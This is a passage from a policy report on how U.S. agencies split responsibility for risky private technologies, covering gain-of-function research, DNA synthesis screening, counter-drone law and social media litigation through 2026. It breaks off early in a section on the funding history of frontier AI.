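Some researchers deliberately make pathogens more dangerous, usually to learn how they might evolve. Critics of this "gain-of-function" work became much more influential after COVID-19, because some scientists and intelligence agencies suspect that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident in China. No one has settled the question. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

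The U.S. government issued the permanent rules in July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. If a project only might produce such a result, a single new review body must examine it first. The policy replaces older rules based on lists of pathogens, so it can cover an organism that no one has seen before. But it is vague, because researchers have to predict whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". The review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers reported no danger. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal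 life-science funding for up to five years.

These penalties are a serious threat to a university but matter little to a company with private investors. The policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal money to adopt similar safeguards, though it warned that those that didn't might be refused grants later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute. Trump's order had called for a strategy on privately funded research, and a proposal for any missing legal powers, by November 2025. Eight months later, the July policy still described this as something a working group would explore.

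NIH is also replacing its 1976 guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules for all biohazards, modified or not, with less paperwork for low-risk work. The rules would cover all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that takes NIH money, including projects NIH doesn't fund. For institutions that take none, NIH asked the public how to encourage "voluntary compliance", which it also sought from Genentech's generation of companies.

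### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers are a promising place to control risk because most laboratories buy their DNA instead of making it. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed voluntary guidance in the *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) required agencies to make their grant recipients buy only from suppliers that screen. Trump's order called for replacing the 2024 framework within 90 days.

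The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. NTI considers the policy a real improvement. Suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using a system that NIST has tested. The 2024 framework had relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not cleared. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

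Several agencies share the work. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST sets the standards and tests the screening systems, while HHS, with the Agriculture Department, keeps the public list of approved suppliers. Reports of suspicious orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, and funding agencies can punish researchers. NIST has the largest new task but no guaranteed money for it. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the funds in time (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

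Other biologists whom 王 quotes point to technical gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could avoid screening by splitting an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify a pathogen without ordering any DNA. Screening is still useful because it raises the skill and patience that an attacker needs, but these gaps are reasons to have other defenses too, such as the vaccines and prepared hospitals that Gronvall recommends.

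The larger gap is again in privately funded work. A supplier with only private customers doesn't have to screen anyone and can undercut competitors that do. Leading American suppliers have therefore endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Rocket companies wanted a single regulator in 1984 for similarly practical reasons.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the commerce secretary to write binding rules. It would require every gene synthesis company that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would check compliance through audits and test orders designed to fool the system, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports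 the bill and says many leading firms already meet its standards. In June, biologists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter that HEAL Security (2026) reposted.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees rare agreement among both parties and the industry, but warns that Congress may still fail to act and that suppliers could gain too much influence over the rules. Supplier influence deserves attention because large suppliers would benefit from standards that smaller rivals can't afford, but congressional inaction is the more pressing danger for now. The Senate bill and a House version, H.R. 10197, will both expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and try again in the next Congress.

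### Who could stop a private experiment

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, recommended in April 2025 creating a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House. The office would bring the many agencies under one strategy and simplify regulation. Such an office might have helped with StarLink, where each agency knew only part of the problem. But the commission was mainly concerned that China could overtake the United States in biotechnology, and the office would coordinate and promote the field, with no power to shut down a laboratory.

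Suppose a company with private investors and its own building wants to make a virus spread more easily. The answer depends on the virus:

- If it is a select agent, such as the most dangerous strains of bird flu, the company must register. The CDC or the Agriculture Department can refuse permission or close the work down.
- If it is not on the list, no federal agency has to approve the experiment in advance. The EPA and FDA would become involved if the company wanted to release the virus outdoors or test it on people.
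- Prosecutors can act if the company has no peaceful purpose, and workplace inspectors can ask a court to stop an immediate danger to employees. Both would first have to learn about the experiment.

In practice, local officials may be the ones who discover an unlicensed laboratory. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building housed an unlicensed private laboratory with about a thousand mice, and containers labeled with the names of at least 20 infectious agents. Local authorities closed it under building and health codes. A company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would face more scrutiny because it still needs the city's permission to work with recombinant DNA.

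## Consumer drones: many agencies, few with power to stop one

Until December 2025, Congress let only four federal departments disable drones, and each only to protect certain sites and events. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated drones as aircraft but had no power to bring down a hostile one. The local officials who closed the Reedley laboratory would probably have broken federal law by jamming or shooting down a drone over it.

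### Military drones and store-bought drones

The U.S. government paid for the development of military drones, bought them and flew them, much as it had with early rockets. The Pentagon's research agency funded a long-endurance drone called Amber in the 1980s. In 1994 the Pentagon hired General Atomics, a California company, to develop a successor, the Predator. It flew over Bosnia the next year and was firing missiles in Afghanistan by late 2001.

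Consumer drones grew out of the hobby trade. DJI, founded in Shenzhen, China, in 2006, started with control systems for model helicopters. In January 2013 it began selling the Phantom, a small $679 drone with four rotors that a beginner could fly out of the box. DJI soon dominated the American market.

Military and consumer drones now overlap. Vincent (2026), in *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*, quotes FBI official Bryan Stevens telling a Pentagon-led meeting that soldiers in the Middle East and police in New Jersey sometimes face drones built from the same airframes. But the military's experience with its own drones had not made it responsible for those Americans bought in shops.

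### A regulator that Congress held back

The FAA's authority over aircraft should have given consumer drones a safety regulator from the start. But in February 2012, eleven months before the Phantom went on sale, Congress barred the FAA from making any new rule about model aircraft flown for fun, as long as their owners met a few conditions, such as following a hobby group's safety guidelines. Model airplane clubs, which had a good safety record, had lobbied for the exemption. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful* points out that the FAA could still act against a hobbyist who endangered other aircraft. However, it could not set requirements for everyone in advance.

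In December 2015 the FAA ordered owners to register their drones anyway, and a hobbyist named John Taylor sued. The FAA argued that registration served the 2012 law's aim of improving aviation safety. In May 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Taylor. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress could repeal its ban on such rules, but that "we must follow the statute as written", as Lawfare reports. Congress restored registration that December. In October 2018 it repealed the ban, and hobbyists must now pass a safety test and stay below 400 feet in most places.

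Commercial drone pilots have needed an FAA certificate since 2016, and most drones must now broadcast their identity and location. These rules help police trace a careless pilot, but an attacker can ignore them.

For years the manufacturer DJI provided a stronger safeguard through software that stopped its drones from taking off near airports and other sensitive sites unless the pilot unlocked the zone. No American law required these blocks, and in January 2025 DJI replaced them with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

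### Why stopping a drone can be a crime

Federal law defines an aircraft as anything designed to fly, which includes a $500 drone. A legal advisory from the Department of Justice (2020) and three other agencies explains which laws someone might break by interfering with one:

| Method | Possible legal problem |
|---|---|
| Watching with radar, cameras or microphones | Little risk under surveillance law |
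| Reading the radio signals between drone and pilot | Laws against wiretapping and recording communications data |
| Jamming the control signal or GPS | Laws protecting licensed radio and satellite transmissions |
| Hacking the drone or taking over its controls | Laws against computer crime and aircraft piracy |
| Using a net, bullet or laser | The law against sabotaging aircraft |

Reading a drone's radio signals is often the best way to find its pilot, so these laws made even detection legally risky. They protect bystanders, though they were not written with drones in mind. A jammer can also disrupt phone calls or a passing airliner's navigation, and a drone that is shot down can hit someone on the ground.

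Congress made exceptions one department at a time. In December 2016 it allowed the Defense and Energy Departments to track, jam, seize or destroy drones that threatened some of their sites. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* lists the military missions that qualify, including nuclear deterrence, missile defense and special operations. The U.S. Code's *Protection of Certain Nuclear Facilities and Assets From Unmanned Aircraft* gives the Energy Department these powers at nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, but not at nuclear power stations.

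The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of October 2018 gave similar powers to the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. They could protect federal buildings, prisons and major events, as well as other mass gatherings if a governor asked. Congress granted these powers for only four years, then renewed them at least nine times between December 2022 and March 2025, according to the history attached to the U.S. Code section on the two departments' powers. One renewal lasted five weeks, which made it hard to plan, buy equipment or train staff.

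### A drone over a stadium or a power plant

Suppose an unknown drone approaches a full football stadium. The FAA bans drones within three nautical miles of large stadiums during major games, so the flight is illegal, but that alone does not give anyone the power to stop it. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defense act, changed who can:

| | Before the act | Since the act |
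|---|---|---|
| Stadium guards | Watch with cameras or radar and call the police | No change |
| Local police | Look for the pilot on the ground; disable the drone only by working through the FBI | Read its signals, jam it, take it over or shoot it down, after federal training |
| FBI and Homeland Security | Disable it at a designated event, or if the governor has asked for help | Also disable it where necessary to enforce the law or protect the public |
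| FAA | Close the airspace and penalize the pilot | No change |

The police must still take several steps before they can stop a drone. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a senior official must sign a plan for the event, and the police must notify the federal authorities in advance. If a drone appears, a certified officer must decide that it poses a credible threat and respond in proportion, using equipment from a federal list. The police must alert the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system that disables drones, and report what happened within 48 hours. An agency that skips the required federal coordination can be fined up to $100,000.

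A drone over a commercial nuclear plant is less likely to be stopped before it does harm than one over a Super Bowl, because power plants don't get the federal teams that guard the game. In September 2019, several drones flew over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on two successive nights, and investigators never identified the pilots. Trained local police are now allowed to protect critical infrastructure from drones, and a plan for a fixed site can last up to a year. A plant's own guards still have no legal power to stop a drone, but Congress has asked for a report on whether to give infrastructure owners that power.

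A plant may soon be able to get a no-drone zone. Congress told the FAA to set up an application process by January 2017, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until May 2026. *Citing National Security Needs, the FCC and FAA Take Steps* (Inman, LeBeau and Perry, 2026) explains that the zones would make it easier to tell lawful flights from suspicious ones, but would not allow owners to jam or capture drones.

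In practice, few police agencies can use the new powers. By 1 July 2026 the FBI's training center in Alabama had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). That is roughly one in 400 of the country's police agencies, which number about 18,000. The course on disabling drones takes two weeks, and small departments may struggle to spare an officer for that long.

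Jamming has a further legal problem because the act exempted police from a list of criminal laws but not from Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids interference with licensed radio. On 2 July staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that police who follow the federal program share the federal government's immunity. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has asked the FCC to reconsider, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes. CTIA argues that the immunity covers only agents of the federal government, and that the new rules treat local police as acting independently.

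CTIA has a point about the wording, because Congress could easily have added one more law to the list. But the act expressly lets police interfere with the radio signals that control a drone, and a court may conclude that Congress would not have authorized something it still meant to forbid. The risk to other people's phone calls is a stronger objection, and CTIA wants a monitored trial first. The FCC's temporary permission for police to use the airwaves lasts 180 days, until about the end of December 2026.

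### New Jersey and El Paso

In November 2024 people in northern New Jersey began reporting large drones at night, some of them near an Army research site. By mid-December the FBI had received about 5,000 tips and considered about 100 worth pursuing. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, airplanes, helicopters and stars, and found no evidence of a threat to public safety. However, the military confirmed some drone flights over two bases in the state. In January 2025 the White House said that the FAA had authorized many of the drones for research and other purposes, but gave few details.

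The government's main failure in New Jersey was taking weeks to tell people what they were seeing. More than a million drones were on the FAA's register at the time, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), and most flights were legal. Local police could not freely use the radio equipment that might have distinguished those flights from the rest. But the episode is weak evidence of danger. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, warned officials in November 2026 that it is easy to confuse feeling vulnerable with facing a threat.

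Late on 10 February 2026 the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, then lifted it within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed "a cartel drone incursion", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Says Cartel Drone Prompted Brief El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026). Unnamed sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) said instead that the agencies had clashed over a military laser, which Homeland Security had fired at an object near an Army base a few days earlier. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's safety on 20 February.

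It remains unclear what the laser was aimed at. An official told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that border officers had shot down a suspected cartel drone. One of ABC's sources said it was a balloon. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the shot hit no target. The poor coordination is better established, because a second incident followed within weeks. On 26 February members of Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone, and the FAA closed more airspace near El Paso.

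The FAA could not order anyone to switch off the laser, which helps explain why it took the drastic step of closing the airspace. By law, the Pentagon must coordinate with the FAA before doing anything that might affect aviation safety. If the transportation secretary warns of a danger to civilian aircraft, the Pentagon must consult about reducing it, but the statute gives the secretary no veto.

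It is also uncertain who would have paid if the laser had damaged an airliner. Victims of the military's counter-drone work can claim under the law on federal negligence, but families who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests lost their claims under that law because it exempts policy decisions. When a private drone hurts someone, the pilot is normally liable, but federal law does not require hobbyists to carry insurance.

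### Bringing the agencies together

President Trump had already begun to coordinate the agencies. In June 2025 he created a White House task force on drones by executive order, and that August the Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 under Ross. Ross's group tests counter-drone equipment and runs an online marketplace where agencies can buy it. It also coordinates the military's work with the FBI and Homeland Security, but it doesn't regulate drones or their pilots.

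In November 2026 five departments signed an agreement on how to test and deploy counter-drone systems, but they have not published it. Vincent (2026), in *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*, reports that a senior FAA official told people to request the text under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA will review each system's safety before agencies use it, which should prevent another surprise like the laser. If the FAA still thinks a system is too risky, the remedy officials describe in Vincent (2026), *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, is for the FAA to take its own protective measures, such as restricting the airspace, as it did in El Paso.

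The men's soccer World Cup in summer 2026 was the first large test of the new arrangements. The FBI detected almost 1,600 drones around the 11 American stadiums and seized more than 700, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026). In a statement posted by the Department of Transportation, FBI director Kash Patel said the teams "took down" over 700, which probably overstates how many they stopped in the air. Partway through the tournament, DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* reported more than 500 seizures but just over 300 drones stopped in the air, so officers must have confiscated many on the ground.

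Most of the pilots were hobbyists looking for photographs, according to *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The tournament therefore showed that federal teams can handle many careless pilots when they know the time and place months ahead. It showed less about how they would handle a determined attacker or an ordinary weekend. CSIS notes that the National Football League alone tracked 2,845 drone incidents in 2023, and the league plays far too many games for the FBI to attend them all.

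### Keeping out foreign drones

The government has acted more decisively on who makes drones. The Army stopped using DJI's products in 2017 because of security concerns, and Congress barred the military from buying Chinese drones in 2019. Federal agencies later warned operators of power grids and other infrastructure that Chinese law lets Beijing collect data from Chinese manufacturers, as Defense Daily's *CISA, FBI Warn Critical Infrastructure Owners And Operators Of Risks* reports.

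These steps did not affect DJI's ordinary American customers. But drones contain radios, and most radio equipment needs FCC approval before sale in the United States. In December 2025 the FCC used this requirement to block new models of foreign-made drones and important parts, though it later exempted some. Already approved models stayed legal. A draft rule in July 2026 also addressed components from listed companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Opponents are challenging the restrictions in court, and a drone trade association complains that American operators still depend on imported cameras, sensors and batteries.

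The restrictions may reduce spying and dependence on China, but they do little to protect a stadium crowd, because an American drone can carry the same explosive and the drones people already own will keep flying for years.

### Permission without a duty

The FAA is close to being a risk owner for accidents. It writes the rules, certifies commercial pilots and can punish people who break the rules. No agency has a comparable role for deliberate attacks. The Justice Department comes closest, since the FBI trains the police and the department helps check that they follow the rules. But the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the Energy Department all keep their own powers. Under the statutes, these departments and the police "may" act against a drone, but none of them has to protect an ordinary football game, and Congress has not decided who would be accountable for a successful attack on one.

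This mostly fits the hypothesis that several agencies end up sharing responsibility for a privately built technology. Congress took almost six years after the Phantom's launch to let the Justice and Homeland Security Departments disable drones, and almost thirteen to let local police do it. However, Congress caused part of the delay by telling the FAA not to regulate hobby drones, which the agency was ready to do before most Americans had seen one. The military's powers to disable drones now expire at the end of 2030, and those of the police a year later.

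## Social media: a private technology whose social harms no agency was given

No federal agency has a duty to protect Americans from the psychological and political harms of social media. Several can address parts of the problem, such as broken privacy promises or foreign spending on elections. In 2026 juries and state attorneys general probably did more to change how Facebook and Instagram treat children than federal agencies had done in the previous two decades.

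### A private product with disputed harms

Of the nine technologies, social media comes closest to being purely private. Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook in his Harvard dormitory in 2004. Private investors paid for its growth, and advertisers soon supplied nearly all its income. Facebook relied on an internet first built with public money, but no agency ordered a social network, ran one or bought enough advertising to set the network's terms.

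Social media's harms are also harder to measure than those of a reactor or a rocket. After an explosion, investigators can count the dead and examine the wreckage. But no one can tell from examining a depressed teenager how much of the depression came from Instagram, and a feed that makes one teenager miserable may help another find friends.

Researchers disagree about the average effect. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, studied Facebook's gradual expansion to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations compared with colleges still waiting for it. That is a small change for a typical student but a worrying one across a whole population. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), by the psychologists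 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. It found that regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being as technology use, which explained at most 0.4% of the variation.

The college study is better evidence of cause, because the timing of Facebook's arrival did not depend on which students were already unhappy. But it covers adults using an early version of Facebook, long before endless video feeds. The surveys cover the right age group, but they mix social media with other screen use and can't separate cause from effect. Even if the average effect is small, a few children could be severely harmed.

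### Section 230

Before 1996, an online service took a legal risk by moderating its users' posts. A New York court ruled in 1995 that Prodigy was the publisher of a defamatory post because it screened its message boards. CompuServe, which did no screening, had escaped a similar claim four years earlier. Congress wanted companies to remove offensive material without fear of lawsuits, so it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. Section 230 also protected services that take material down in good faith. Federal criminal law and copyright law still apply to online services.

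The first important test involved Kenneth Zeran of Seattle. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the attack. The advertisements listed Zeran's telephone number, though he had nothing to do with them, and soon he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first post after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was like a bookseller, who can be liable for a defamatory book after learning what is in it.

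In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected this argument and ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. The judges worried that companies would otherwise delete anything that drew a complaint, since checking millions of posts would cost far more. That danger is real, but the ruling also let companies ignore complaints that were plainly true. Other courts followed it, and in 2023 the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Section 230 also covers a platform's recommendations.

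The Price-Anderson Act limited reactor owners' liability but guaranteed a fund for victims. Section 230 removed most of platforms' liability for users' posts without creating another way to compensate victims, so people like Zeran bore the loss themselves.

### Why platforms need no license

The First Amendment rules out most licensing. The FCC licenses broadcasters, and the Supreme Court has allowed it limited control over their programs because radio frequencies are scarce. In 1997 the Court refused to extend that reasoning to the internet. Much of what people fear on social media, including false medical advice and posts that glorify extreme thinness, is legal speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court also treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as speech. An agency that had to approve a feed before its release would almost certainly lose in court.

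### The agencies with part of the job

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has the most power. It can act against deceptive practices, and against unfair ones that cause substantial injury, but it can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after misleading users about privacy. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million users through a personality quiz. The FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

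The new order, which lasts 20 years, created a privacy committee on Facebook's board and made Zuckerberg certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against it because it left the business of collecting data for advertising largely intact. The FTC also enforces a 1998 law on collecting data from children under 13, and since May 2026 it has enforced a law that gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Its attempt to break up Meta, Facebook's parent company, failed in November 2025, when a judge found that Meta had no illegal monopoly. None of these laws addresses a feed that keeps a 14-year-old awake at night if the company describes the feed honestly.

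The Federal Election Commission regulates political money. It can require online political advertisements to name their sponsors, and it enforces the ban on foreign spending to influence American elections. But the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election mostly published ordinary, unpaid posts, which Facebook estimated had reached as many as 126 million people. The commission has no general power over such posts, and in spring 2025 it lost the quorum it needs to act.

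The FBI set up a task force on foreign influence in 2017 and gave platforms tips about suspicious accounts. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, forwarded election officials' reports of false posts about voting. Neither could order a post removed, but Republicans increasingly saw these contacts as censorship. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security closed a new disinformation board within months of announcing it, and CISA stopped forwarding posts. Missouri and Louisiana sued that year. A judge restricted officials' contacts with platforms in 2023, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries. The Court did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force, and CISA halted its election disinformation work.

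The Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesperson on public health, can only advise. Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, warned in 2023 that no one had shown social media to be safe enough for children. A year later he called for warning labels like those on cigarettes, but he needed Congress to require them.

### TikTok and foreign control

Congress was much more decisive about TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users whose parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China and must obey Chinese intelligence laws. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts the history in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In August 2020 President Trump tried to ban dealings with ByteDance under an emergency economic law, but judges found that he had exceeded the powers it gave him. Talks on a security agreement then failed under President Biden.

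House members introduced a new bill on 5 March 2024. The House passed it eight days later by 352 to 65, and after the Senate approved a revised version, Biden signed it on 24 April. The bill became law in 50 days, though officials had been warning of the danger for almost four years. The act required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States by 19 January 2025. If it refused, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok running would face heavy fines. The government could regulate any mass-market app through app stores and hosting companies, so the main obstacles to licensing American platforms are constitutional and political rather than technical.

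The Court upheld the act unanimously two days before the deadline. It based its decision on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, and declined to rely on the fear that China would manipulate the feed. Justice Neil Gorsuch praised that restraint in a separate opinion: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The ruling therefore gives Congress little legal support for regulating an American company's feed.

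The act let the president grant one extension of up to 90 days if he certified progress toward a sale. Trump, who had returned to office the day after the deadline, instead issued five orders delaying enforcement. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, each took 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors hold the rest.

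The new company says it will retrain TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American data and keep that data on Oracle's computers. But the company licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, which also kept the American advertising and shopping businesses. The act rules out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm", so it is doubtful that the deal complies. Congress left that judgment to the president, who had arranged the sale.

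### The trials of 2026

With no federal agency regulating the harm to children, families and states sued the companies. Their lawyers got around Section 230 by basing their claims on the companies' own designs and statements instead of users' posts. An appeals court had allowed this approach in 2021, in a case over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving.

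The first jury verdict on social media addiction came in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. Kaley, the 20-year-old plaintiff, had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since she was a small child and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% to Meta and the rest to Google's YouTube, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta replied that teenage mental health cannot be linked to a single app. It also argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform, and that Section 230 therefore protected it (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). This is a serious objection, because endless scrolling would not be addictive without interesting content. The trial judge let the verdict stand in June, and ABC News'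 *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported the appeal in July.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about child sexual exploitation and mental health risks on its platforms. It imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million to repair the damage, comparing the platforms to factories and children's psychological harm to their pollution. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) describes the changes he ordered, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal. The two sums total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) gives as roughly $60 billion.

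Meta settled the largest child-safety case on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in California. It denied the allegations but agreed to limit minors to two hours a day by default and block their use from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts these restrictions. It must also hide "like" counts from minors and admit an independent auditor, who can take concerns to the state attorneys general (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026)). In October a New Mexico judge ruled in a separate case about privacy and content moderation, which partly concerned Cambridge Analytica.

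| Case | What Meta owes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles | $4.2 million | Meta has appealed |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| 51 states and territories, child safety | $12.1 billion over ten years, plus up to $5 billion if rivals adopt similar protections | Settled |
| New Mexico, privacy and moderation | $25 billion, plus 15% interest a year | Meta has signaled an appeal |

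Lawsuits forced changes that Congress had not managed to require. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor quoted in Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), thinks some of them would have been hard to achieve through legislation. But a court can bind only the companies in the case, while a regulator could set one rule for every platform. Biedscheid left infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations alone because Meta's competitors use them too. The settlement uses incentives to address the same problem, and its daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms.

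The penalties also vary widely. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, notes that 46 other states and two territories settled their privacy cases for $459 million in total, less than a fiftieth of what the judge awarded New Mexico. Meta argues that a fine this large is unconstitutional and that the state never showed anyone relied on the company's statements. An appeals court may well find the sum excessive.

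Thousands of similar suits remain, and companies have begun to settle before juries decide. Meta settled with a second teenager during her Los Angeles trial in October (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)). Settlements compensate victims sooner but leave the Section 230 question unanswered.

### Whether one agency should be in charge

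Congress is divided over how much to demand of platforms. In June 2026 the House passed a package of child-safety bills by 267 to 117. The package left out a "duty of care", which senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). This is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Like the bills on DNA screening, these will expire in early January unless both chambers pass the same text.

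If the FTC enforced a duty of care, it would come close to being the risk owner for children. Civil liberties groups object that companies would protect themselves by hiding lawful material on sexuality or mental illness, much as the judges in Zeran's case feared. They also worry about who would decide what counts as harm. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that television stations could face consequences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended his show within hours. If the FCC could exert that pressure with its limited powers over broadcasters, any president would be tempted to misuse an agency in charge of all online speech. On this view, scattered and incomplete oversight is safer than a single regulator.

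The argument is convincing against an agency that judges posts, but weaker against one that sets rules for overnight notifications, age checks, data collection and outside audits, because officials could enforce those rules without reading what anyone wrote. Recommendation algorithms fall between the two because they are a product feature that may harm children and, after *Moody*, may also be the company's speech.

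## Frontier AI: why companies built it and which agencies now hold parts of its risk

Frontier AI comes from the same industry as social media, and Google and Meta build both. But the government's involvement in AI goes back much further. The armed forces and science agencies paid for much of US AI research for half a century before private investors took over. Those grants never gave any agency authority over the technology. By December 2026, several federal bodies each dealt with part of the risk, but Congress had made none of them responsible for all of it.

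### From military grants to private capital

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network paid for by the Navy's research office. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. From 1963 DARPA gave millions of dollars a year to AI groups at a few universities. DARPA cut back in the 1970s, when Congress wanted research with a clearer military use. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent about $1 billion on a program whose goals included a self-driving military vehicle, but the program missed most of them.

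Some of the most important public funding for AI came from Canada. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, left Pittsburgh for Toronto in 1987, partly because he didn't want to depend on the Pentagon. In 2012 he and two students entered a network in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. It got about 15% wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that American university researchers had built with help from the National Science Foundation. The students trained the network on two video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

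Google bought the team's company for $44 million a few months later. Researchers soon found that networks kept improving with more data and computing, and the bills grew quickly. Stanford's AI Index estimates that the computing for the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost about $900 in 2017. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is $78 million.

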